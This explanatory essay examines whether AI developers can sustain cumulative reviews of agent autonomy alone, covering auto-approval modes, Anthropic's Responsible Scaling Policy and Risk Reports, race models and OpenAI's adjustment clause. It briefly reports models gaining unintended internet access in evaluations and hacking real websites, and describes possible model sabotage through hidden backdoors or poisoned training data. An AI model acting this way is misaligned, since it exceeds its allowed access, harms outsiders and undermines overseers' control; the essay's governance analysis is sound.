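# Cumulative reviews of AI autonomy: can one developer adopt them alone, or must the whole industry be bound?

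## What a cumulative autonomy review is, and who could require one

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions as well as answer questions. It can run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages and, more recently, buy things. Developers largely decide how much their agents may do without a person's approval, and they have been expanding this in small steps. Each step is an *autonomy grant*, a decision that lets an AI system do something it previously could not do without human approval. A *cumulative autonomy review* is a scheduled review that judges all autonomy grants together, comparing the system with a fixed earlier baseline rather than with the previous version.

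The fixed baseline matters because steps that each look harmless compared with the one before can still add up to a large change. The commercial difficulty is that a developer that takes such reviews seriously will sometimes hold back or withdraw a feature that its rivals keep selling. One company may be able to keep up the practice alone, or agreements, standards or law may have to bind the whole industry.

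### How autonomy grows in practice

Coding agents have left the best record. The initial settings of Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, required approval for every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In March 2026 Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview for one group of customers. In this mode a second model, the classifier, checks each action, lets safe ones through and blocks risky ones. Auto mode became generally available on 10 July. Under the schedule in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps.

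OpenAI gave its coding agent, Codex, similar autonomy in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and used to ask the user before acting outside it. Now a separate agent can approve or deny those requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under the old setting. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and denied 7, and only 3 of the 720 ended with a question to the user. Trębacz and colleagues hope agents will eventually have the same level of permissions as employees, but say this is not yet the case.

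Spending is at an earlier stage. In June 2026 Visa announced that it had connected its payment network to ChatGPT, so the chatbot can complete purchases as well as recommend them, within spending limits and approval steps. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that the arrangement could eventually let coding agents buy computing power and software services. Visa expects customers to approve most purchases at first, but its product chief, Jack Forestell, said that after a thousand such approvals the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" (Ortutay and Sweet, *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*, 2026).

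Other grants of autonomy attract less notice. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, leaves research agents running overnight in auto mode and reviews their finished code in the morning. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found, in a sample of nearly a million actions, that some agents send meeting reminders largely on their own. Most of this work is low-stakes, and only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

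Users also grant AI agents autonomy. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they have not simply stopped watching it. But a developer that listed only its own product decisions would miss this gradual increase in autonomy.

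### Twelve grants in a year

The following numbers are illustrative and measure no real product. A company begins January with an office agent and gives it one new permission a month: to run commands, to message colleagues, to email customers, to spend up to a limit, to work overnight, and so on. Each grant raises the agent's expected harm (the probability of each bad outcome times its severity, added up) by 5% over the previous version. The company's rule is to accept any release that raises expected harm by less than 10%. All twelve grants pass. At the end of December expected harm stands at

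1.05¹² ≈ 1.80

times the January baseline. That is a rise of 80%, and nobody at the company has ever approved a rise of more than 5%.

If the same 10% rule had applied to the total increase since January, it would have stopped the series at the second grant, because two 5% increases compound to 10.25%. A company that wants autonomy to grow at all therefore needs a second, larger tolerance for the total, and must use judgement to set it.

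*Re-baselining* means reassessing the whole system from a fixed reference point, as if the company were proposing every later addition at once. In December, the reviewers would have to decide whether they would give January's agent all twelve permissions today, with an 80% rise in expected harm. A June review would have covered six permissions and a 34% rise. The review doesn't change the agent unless someone acts on the result.

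An *autonomy cap* limits the total autonomy a system may hold, so a new grant must fit under the cap or replace an old one. If expected harm is the proxy for total autonomy and the cap is 1.5 times the January level, eight grants fit (1.05⁸ ≈ 1.48). The ninth, in September, would bring the total to 1.55 times that level, so the company has to refuse it or revoke an earlier one.

A *feature sunset* is a date on which an autonomy grant ends unless someone renews it. If each grant lasts six months and nobody renews any, the agent never holds more than six of the permissions at once, and expected harm levels off at about 1.34. But sunsets limit accumulation only if whoever renews a grant looks at the total. A manager who looks at one expiring grant by itself sees that dropping it would lower expected harm by a little under 5%, which hardly seems worth a dispute with the customers who use it.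 If the manager renews every grant for this reason, expected harm is back at 1.80 by December.

Re-baselining requires an assessment, a cap requires the developer to hold back a feature, and a sunset requires it to withdraw one that customers already have and may have come to depend on. A developer that can manage the assessment may well be unable to manage the withdrawal, so whether one company could act alone depends on the mechanism.

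The example also puts every grant on a single scale, although Shajari (2026) points out in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that some sets of permissions cannot be ranked against each other. It also assumes that every grant raises harm, but some may lower it. To test auto mode, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, which swapped one plainly dangerous command into each session's approval prompts. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. If that carries over to real work, switching to auto mode would lower harm, so its factor in the multiplication should be below one. Ten grants that each add 5% and two that each remove 15% would leave the year's total at about 1.18.

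Still, the experiment compared auto mode with people as they click through prompts today. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of prompts, and that the testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. A fixed baseline is meant to keep the standard from falling as reviewers' attention drops. Auto mode would probably also do better than fresh reviewers, since 89% is far above 17%. Volume is a harder problem, because total harm depends on both the rate per command and the number of actions, and the experiment measured only the rate. Auto mode is meant to let agents run longer and do more, and business customers who use it ship about 25% more code changes. The published figures also cover only Claude Code, while the October default applies to most Claude apps.

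It is uncertain whether developers drift in the way the arithmetic allows. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that each generation of AI systems that passes without catastrophe widens what developers implicitly accept as safe for the next. One of their precedents is MCAS, the flight-control software behind two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing first designed it for rare situations, then expanded its authority, and judged each change acceptable at the time. Barkett and colleagues concede that they cannot prove the same process is under way in AI development, where the evidence also fits companies that are learning as they go.

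### Reviewing autonomy and pausing training

A cumulative autonomy review examines what AI systems already in use are allowed to do without approval, and it can let training continue. Much of the recent argument about restraint in AI concerns training pauses, which stop work on more capable models, so its conclusions do not transfer directly to these reviews.

Autonomy and capability can vary independently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats autonomy as a design decision distinct from capability. A highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action has less autonomy than a weak one that runs all day unsupervised. In Claude Code, for example, the permission mode determines what the agent may do without asking. The modes described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* range from only reading files, to also editing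 them, to doing anything subject to background safety checks. A user can switch modes mid-session without changing the model.

Usage data support the same conclusion. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of unattended work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause. A developer could therefore pause training for a year and keep granting autonomy. It could also freeze every permission while switching to a stronger model, which is one reason Shajari would reconsider an agent's authority when its model, tools or surroundings change.

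A developer also risks less by refusing a permission than by pausing. If it pauses, it can lose its place at the frontier. Refusing a permission makes one product somewhat less convenient and may lose it some customers, but the developer can grant the permission later. A company that could not sustain a pause alone might therefore still manage a review.

### Who could require a review

A developer's obligation to hold reviews can take several forms, listed below roughly from easiest to hardest to escape.

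| Form of obligation | What it would mean here | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal rule | Management schedules reviews and need tell nobody outside | Management, without notice |
| Unilateral commitment | The developer promises to hold reviews whatever its rivals do; a public promise binds it more than a private one | The developer, at some cost to its reputation |
| Competitor-contingent commitment | The developer promises to hold them only if its rivals do the same, or only while it leads them | The developer, once it judges that the condition no longer holds |
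| Joint agreement | Several developers promise one another to hold them | Any party willing to leave |
| Technical standard | A standards body defines a proper review, and auditors can check for it | The standards body; a developer may also ignore it unless customers or the law insist |
| Law | A legislature requires reviews and a regulator enforces the duty | The legislature |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes several of these forms. It is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. Its unilateral commitments include periodic risk reports, though Anthropic's board can amend the policy. A competitor-contingent commitment applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon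 follow. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believed its lead was significant.

For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends that third parties govern all the relevant developers, with standards bodies and auditors as a possible stopgap. Its reason is that developers face a *collective action problem*, in which they would all benefit if everyone held back, but each one gains by not doing so.

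All of that concerns severe risks from models. Neither this policy nor any of the proposals below requires a review specifically of accumulated autonomy. Another developer's framework, a technical standard or a statute may contain such a requirement, but for now the debate is about related measures: safety frameworks, periodic risk reports and training pauses.

An older version of Anthropic's policy came closer in form to a cumulative autonomy review. From October 2024, it called for a comprehensive assessment after effective compute (a measure of the scale and efficiency of training) grew fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after training. The trigger was accumulated capability rather than accumulated permissions.

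*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a red line scientists proposed in 2024: no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The paper recommends that developers understand how their systems are trained and tested even as AI agents take over the work, detect agents that misuse computing power, tell governments about emerging catastrophic risks, and secure their software against theft. The paper's thresholds aren't binding on any company, and a developer could follow all four recommendations without adding up the autonomy it has granted its AI systems.

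Mechanisms similar to caps and sunsets already exist, mostly in designs for controlling a single agent. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats autonomy as a "budgeted privilege", limited by money, risk and human attention. *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets six ceilings on what an agent may do with delegated authority, including one on irreversible effects. These are set anew for each session, so they would not capture the effect of a year of product decisions. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) puts a hard expiry date on a long-running agent's standing permission, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls for permissions to be continuously validated and automatically revoked. A cap also needs a measure, and *Recursive Governance* (2026) offers scores from 1 to 5 for autonomy and 1 to 10 for impact, though its parameters still need to be calibrated on real operations.

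The closest proposal to an outside cap is the autonomy certificate in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. A third party, such as a government agency or a nonprofit evaluator, would certify the highest of five autonomy levels at which an agent may operate. The levels range from the user directing the work to the user only observing and, if necessary, switching the agent off. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools, model or working environment changed, but the certifier could speed up renewal for minor updates by relying on the previous approval. Twelve minor updates could pass this way in a year, each judged against the one before, unless the certifier also periodically compared the agent with the version it first approved.

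## The case for acting alone

A developer can list the permissions its agents hold, schedule a review and act on the result without a certifier or anyone else's approval. The argument for doing so is partly self-interest, because the review forces discipline inside the company and prevents harm that the company itself would suffer. A review could also benefit others, since rivals may copy the practice and lawmakers may draw on the evidence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the longest-running test of these claims. The company has maintained it since September 2023, through nine versions, but it deals with severe risks from models and so is only partly relevant to autonomy grants.

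### What the developer itself gains

A company that cares only about its own balance sheet should still review its autonomy grants if

sH > c + r

Here H is the expected harm that the review prevents, s is the share of it that would have fallen on the company, c is the cost of the review, and r is the profit the company gives up by refusing or withdrawing permissions. Suppose, with invented figures, that H is $10 million, s is 30% and c is $0.5 million. The company avoids $3 million in harm, so it gains from the review if the lost profit is below $2.5 million. If the lost profit were $4 million, it would rather keep the permissions, even though other people bear $7 million of the expected harm. Rules that bind its rivals would help in that case by reducing r, since customers could no longer get the withheld feature elsewhere.

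The share s is highest when agents work inside the company. Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how the company's own models might sabotage it, for example by hiding backdoors in its code or poisoning the training data of later models. Anthropic considers this very unlikely if people heavily review the models' work, but highly plausible if models routinely do significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. The likelihood also depends on the models' goals and on monitoring. A developer can move from heavy review to very little oversight through a series of small grants of autonomy. The resulting danger to its own code and research is much the same whatever its rivals do.

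Harm to outsiders also hurts the developer, though more slowly. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses three incidents that year in which Anthropic's models gained unintended internet access during evaluations and hacked real websites. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to the company that its account was "troubling on its own terms", since the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. But a company can lose no more than it is worth. Other people bear any harm beyond that, so s shrinks as the harm grows. The selfish argument is therefore strongest for everyday accidents and weakest for the catastrophes that the RSP addresses.

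### What Anthropic hoped for in 2023

When Anthropic wrote the RSP, language models were essentially chat interfaces. It built the policy on if-then commitments, which required the company to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model passed a certain capability level, such as being able to help make biological weapons. When it released version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) looked back at how it had expected these commitments to help.

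Anthropic had hoped its policy would be an "internal forcing function", meaning that staff would build safeguards faster because they had to treat them as requirements for launching a model. It also hoped for a "race to the top", in which other companies would adopt similar policies and these would grow into industry standards or laws. Whenever a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would apply its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It expected some later safeguards, such as stopping misuse by state attackers, to be difficult or impossible for one company, but hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help.

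By Anthropic's account, the forcing function worked. To meet ASL-3, which is mainly about chemical and biological weapons, the company developed classifiers that screen both what users ask and what the model answers. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, alone and "at reasonable costs", though it gives no figure. Anthropic seems to have kept meeting safety goals it sets itself. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October, almost three months early.

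Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are meant to block help with weapons such as nerve agents, and probably few paying customers want that help. A cap or a sunset on autonomy would take away something customers use every day, so the company would lose more profit. The ASL-3 record is good evidence that a company can make itself do expensive engineering, but weaker evidence that it can make itself withdraw a popular feature.

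Within a few months, Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), count eleven other companies with such frameworks and say that many used Anthropic's as their model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes one way the company influences its rivals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits accept a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that this influence is stronger when Anthropic leads the field, and that leading also speeds the field up.

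A practice also spreads more easily once someone has reduced the work it takes. Anthropic argues in the February report that a frontier company is the best place to learn how to run safety practices while staying competitive, and that rivals and policymakers are more likely to adopt them afterwards. This applies well to cumulative autonomy reviews, because the scales that researchers have proposed for adding up permissions still need calibration on real operations, and a developer that produced a usable scale would save its rivals much of that work.

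So far, Anthropic's rivals have copied little beyond the practice of publishing a framework. Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic had begun to explain its decisions to proceed with a model in a more structured way than any other frontier company. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's looser 2026 policy as an excuse to weaken their own.

Lawmakers also borrowed from the frameworks, which Williams and Freund describe as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. One aim in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is for AI safety to be a universal practice "backstopped by law". This influence on legislation is perhaps the best public argument for starting alone, because legislators can more easily require something a company has already shown to be workable.

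Anthropic's other hopes failed. The thresholds produced little agreement about risk, because Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had passed one. Its models came to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments moved slowly. Some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research institute RAND, for example, describes its strictest security standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic responded by dropping its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and by separating what it would do alone from what it recommends for the industry.

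An autonomy review would avoid some of this trouble. Someone in the company can check the settings to see whether an agent may email customers without asking, which is much easier than answering the scientific question of whether a model could help build a weapon. Reviewers would still have to estimate the harm, but they could at least agree on what the company had allowed the agent to do.

### The nearest thing to a cumulative review

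The RSP has always had a timetable for reassessing models. At first, Anthropic had to reassess a model after a fourfold rise in effective compute or three months of accumulated post-training improvements. On paper, small improvements could therefore accumulate for no more than three months before someone reviewed them together. In October 2024, Anthropic extended this interval to six months, saying the shorter one had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly and developing better methods.

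Since February 2026 the company has instead published Risk Reports every three to six months. It tested the format in 2025 with a report on its safeguards and a pilot report on sabotage (Anthropic, 2025). It showed the redacted passages of the sabotage report to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A Risk Report covers every model Anthropic has released publicly, as well as internal models that pose significantly more risk of sabotage or automated research than the models in an earlier report. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is covered automatically.

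For each threat, Anthropic has to set out what its models can do, which safeguards it has, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk. It estimates how much risk its systems add to the risk from rivals' systems, and how much the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. It also explains how its safeguards have changed since the previous report and whether its decisions to use new models internally still seem reasonable.

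The second *Risk Report* (August 2026) corrected the first, published in February. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters had been off on platforms where contractors chat with its models, a lapse described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters were still off when the February report came out, and that report had not treated those platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic changed its February rating from very low to low and warned of "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

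Anthropic also raised its current risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was keeping its strongest model internal but not slowing development broadly. Withholding it is weak evidence that the review restrained anyone, since Mowshowitz points out that the model may be specialised for internal work. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in late November, but this pause also applies to releases, not autonomy grants.

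Outsiders have found the reports useful but flawed. Mowshowitz was sceptical at first and now says he was wrong, because Anthropic has disclosed alarming things that it did not have to. He also complains that in the August report Anthropic several times concedes versions of his objections without changing its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the February report. The evaluators had access to five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and to its answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text after the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the August report alone for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but removed nothing.

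The reports did less well at finding problems early. According to the Casar letter, Anthropic began searching its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. That disclosure prompted the search, rather than Anthropic's own timetable. Scheduled reviews mostly lead people to recheck what is already on their list, so an autonomy review could miss a permission that a team had granted without recording it.

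Risk Reports meet part of the definition of a cumulative autonomy review because they assess the company's activities together and on a schedule. One of their threat categories depends partly on how heavily people rely on AI systems and how much access those systems have. If a capable enough model is already in use, a developer could enter that category just by giving the model new permissions.

The look-back has no fixed baseline, because it compares each report with the one before. The ratings are something like a fixed scale, since "low" ought to mean the same in February and August, but the grades are wide. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the overall risk for its model Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for previous models. Risk could rise several times like this without changing grade, much as twelve 5% steps each stayed under the 10% rule in the earlier example.

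Anthropic's record of meeting its deadlines is fairly good where it is public. In an October 2024 entry in its update log (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit. The log has no similar account of compliance with the six-month rule that followed. Anthropic published the first Risk Report with the new policy on 24 February 2026 and the second on 14 August, ten days short of the six-month maximum.

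On 8 July, however, Anthropic had amended the policy to let a report describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. The report published on 14 August described the company as of 15 July, the full 30 days earlier. Auto mode became a default in Claude Code on the day of publication. The next report, due by mid-February 2027, is the first that must take account of that change, and only as far as it bears on catastrophic risk. Auto mode went from research preview to default in about five months, so a six-monthly review could miss every step in between, even if it were on time.

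### Learning or erosion

The RSP has itself changed in many small steps, and Anthropic records how each version differs from the previous one. As of the 2 December update to Anthropic's policy page (2026), the latest version was 3.4, from July 2026. The table compares the policy's main stages directly.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must reassess | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months of improvements | After a fourfold rise, or six months of improvements | Every three to six months, with extra analyses of some new models |
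| Ability to replicate autonomously | Triggers stricter safeguards | Prompts more testing | No separate threshold |
| Form of the evidence | Tests specified in advance | A case that the model is far enough from each threshold | A reasoned assessment of overall risk |

Anthropic seems to have lengthened the interval because it learned from experience. Some of its tests under the three-month rule had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, so they may have understated what the models could do. Poor tests are a good reason to allow more time, though a three-day delay would not have justified doubling the interval.

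The autonomy threshold is harder to judge. In 2023 Anthropic treated a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which leads to further evaluation and faster preparation but no automatic change in safeguards. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it studied the threats, and that it no longer believed these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, required ASL-3 safeguards. This explanation is plausible, but a company that was gradually weakening its commitments without good reason could have given the same one. Anthropic had also replaced the autonomy tasks named in its policy before updating the policy, and it listed this among its own possible lapses.

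The timing looks worse for another threshold, which a model would cross once it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, it removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. It also removed the duty to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Anthropic's earlier promise of sabotage reports for clearly more capable models partly offsets this, and it published one such report, also on 10 February. It has since reworded the remaining threshold twice. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to redefine any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses, and wants it to be much harder to change a rule that is about to apply.

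Opinions on version 3.0 as a whole differ along similar lines. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), says it broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though he grants that readers easily got the impression it was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it. They prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow. They also cite Anthropic's argument that the old rules gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, which could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

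That argument explains why the old thresholds worked badly, but not why the replacement for the researcher threshold had to be higher. Erosion seems a better description of that change. The reviews have become broader since 2023, and their ratings less flattering to the company. Anthropic has kept reviewing on its own for three years, but it has weakened several of the consequences that were supposed to follow from the reviews. To catch such weakening in its own conduct, a developer could re-baseline its review policy every year along with its agents.

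## The case that competition defeats a lone reviewer

Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026 mainly because of competition. It argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to less careful rivals without making anyone safer. The same could happen with autonomy grants, because a developer that withdraws a permission gives up its benefits and may lose customers to a rival that keeps it. But some developers would gain from a review even if every rival skipped it, depending largely on how much their own carelessness would hurt them.

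### A model with two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to hold a cumulative autonomy review and act on it, or to skip it. The review costs c. A developer gains g in extra business if it skips while its rival reviews, and loses s if it reviews while its rival skips. Skipping also leads to incidents, which cost the skipper h and the other developer e, for example because one developer's incident makes customers wary of all agents. Suppose also that g is smaller than s, as it would be if some customers who leave a cautious developer give up on agents instead of going to its rival.

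If the rival reviews, the developer gets −c by reviewing and g − h by skipping, so it does better to review when h > c + g. If the rival skips, it gets −c − s − e by reviewing and −h − e by skipping, so it does better to review when h > c + s. The spillover e appears in neither condition. The developer can't change what its rival's incidents cost it, and it ignores what its own incidents cost the rival. There are then three cases:

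- If h exceeds c + s, the developer reviews alone.
- If h lies between c + g and c + s, it reviews only if it trusts its rival to review too.
- If h is below c + g, it skips whatever its rival does, though both would prefer joint review to joint skipping whenever h + e exceeds c.

The table gives one developer's payoffs for c = 2, g = 1, s = 3 and e = 3, which put the two thresholds at 3 and 5. The numbers are illustrative and are not based on any real company.

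| What the developers do | Payoff | h = 6 | h = 4 | h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both review | −c | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| It reviews, its rival skips | −c − s − e | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| It skips, its rival reviews | g − h | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Both skip | −h − e | −9 | −7 | −4 |

At h = 6 the developer does better to review whether its rival reviews (−2 against −5) or skips (−8 against −9). At h = 4 it does best to match its rival, a situation that game theorists call a stag hunt. If p is the probability that the rival reviews, the developer should review when

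p > (c + s − h) / (s − g)

which here means a probability above one half. At h = 1 the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better to skip whatever the other does, so both skip and end up with −4, although joint review would have left them with −2.

The earlier test for a selfish developer, sH > c + r, makes the same comparison with a fixed lost profit r. Here h takes the place of sH, and the lost profit is g or s, depending on the rival. (In the earlier test, s was a share of the harm and not a loss of business.)

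The model leaves out, among other things, the effects of many rivals and of repeated play. If one skipper is enough to take the customers, a developer has to trust every rival to review. When each rival independently reviews with a probability of 90%, the chance that all of them review is 53% with six rivals and 48% with seven, and 48% is already too low for the developer at h = 4. Repeated play helps cooperation, because developers that compete year after year can answer a skipped review by skipping in return. At h = 1 that threat can sustain joint review if each developer values a payoff next year at more than half of the same payoff this year, but only if each can see whether the other reviewed.

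Developers also don't know h. A company that believes h is 1 when it is really 6 will skip a review it should have held even alone, and holding the review is one of the better ways to learn the true value. The payoffs also count only the two companies, so if h + e is below c, both are better off when neither holds a review, however much harm outsiders suffer.

### Earlier work on AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, but a careless winner is likely to cause a disaster for everyone. The danger can rise with the number of teams and with the enmity between them, meaning how bad each team thinks it would be if another won. Surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams can see one another's capabilities, because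 the leader can then take only the precautions its lead allows, and in a close race those are very few.

Permissions are quite visible, since developers advertise what their agents can do unattended. But in the model the winner takes everything, whereas no company wins the market for good by being first to let an agent send email without asking. A race over permissions should therefore be milder than the one in the model.

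*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) is more hopeful. It names five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate, each corresponding to a quantity in the two-developer model: they trust each other (a high p), gain more from cooperating together (a low c), lose less by cooperating alone (a low s), gain less by exploiting a cooperator (a low g), and fare worse if nobody cooperates (a high h + e). Trust alone helps only a developer whose h lies between the two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, a developer skips the review even when it is certain that its rival will review, so the payoffs would have to change.

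### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy implied that the company would stop training or deploying a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund point out that this promise always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version extended the exception to cases where any other developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In those cases, Anthropic would also have put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. A developer at h = 4 behaves in roughly this way, holding back for as long as it expects its rivals to.

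Before version 3.0, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic attributed the change to the disappointments described earlier: ambiguous thresholds, a political climate that had turned against regulation, and requirements that no company could meet alone. Only some of these concern competition. Ambiguous thresholds would be a problem even for a developer with no rivals. RAND says the strictest security standard will probably require help from the national security community, so a slower race would not be enough to make it achievable. The political climate does bear on competition, because regulation could have bound rivals too.

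Anthropic argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the more responsible ones could no longer carry out useful safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor repeated, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic is claiming more here than the two-developer model does. In the model, a lone reviewer loses business, but its rival is no more dangerous as a result. If holding back hands influence to a careless rival, that rival's incidents might cost e′ instead of e, and the developer would review alone only when

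h > c + s + (e′ − e)

With e′ = 5, the threshold rises from 5 to 7, so the developer at h = 6, which would have reviewed alone, now skips the review if its rival does. A pause in frontier training might plausibly shift that much influence, but a company seems much less likely to lose its say over AI safety because its office agent asks for approval before emailing customers.

Anthropic still makes some promises that don't depend on what its rivals do. It kept its ASL-3 safeguards and took on a new duty to publish risk reports. It no longer promises to pause alone, which could have set it back far more. Williams and Freund think it could have added other promises that would burden it little, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability. A scheduled autonomy review is more like these than like a pause. The February change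 is therefore weak evidence that competition would stop a developer from reviewing, and better evidence that it would weaken whatever is supposed to follow a bad result.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI had written its own exception ten months earlier in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it creates a new kind of threat. Both levels call for safeguards. But if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area.

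OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to back that up. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above medium risk. The clause is somewhat narrower than that report suggests, because it lets OpenAI lower its safeguards but not abandon them.

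These conditions keep OpenAI above its rival, but the rival still determines how low OpenAI may go. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80, and another developer released a comparable system at 40. OpenAI could then drop to 41 if it judged that doing so would hardly raise overall risk, and the rival's release would already have raised the baseline for that judgement. A third company with the same clause could follow, so the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for the rest.

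OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. The clause's special conditions do not apply to these routine assessments.

The clause is about severe risks from models, but it could extend to autonomy grants. OpenAI lists system designs with restricted permissions among its safeguards against a misaligned model. If a rival gave a similarly capable agent much broader permissions, OpenAI could in principle cite this as a reason to relax its own restrictions. The framework requires OpenAI to revisit an earlier assessment when significant new features make it out of date, but twelve small grants in a year might never trigger that requirement. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

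### Marginal risk as an argument

Both exceptions rely on *marginal risk analysis*, the argument that one developer's system adds little risk because rivals' systems impose the risk anyway. Anthropic's current policy permits this argument but makes it harder to use. If the company finds that industry-wide risk is high and uses the argument as part of its justification for going ahead, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic has also promised to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small.

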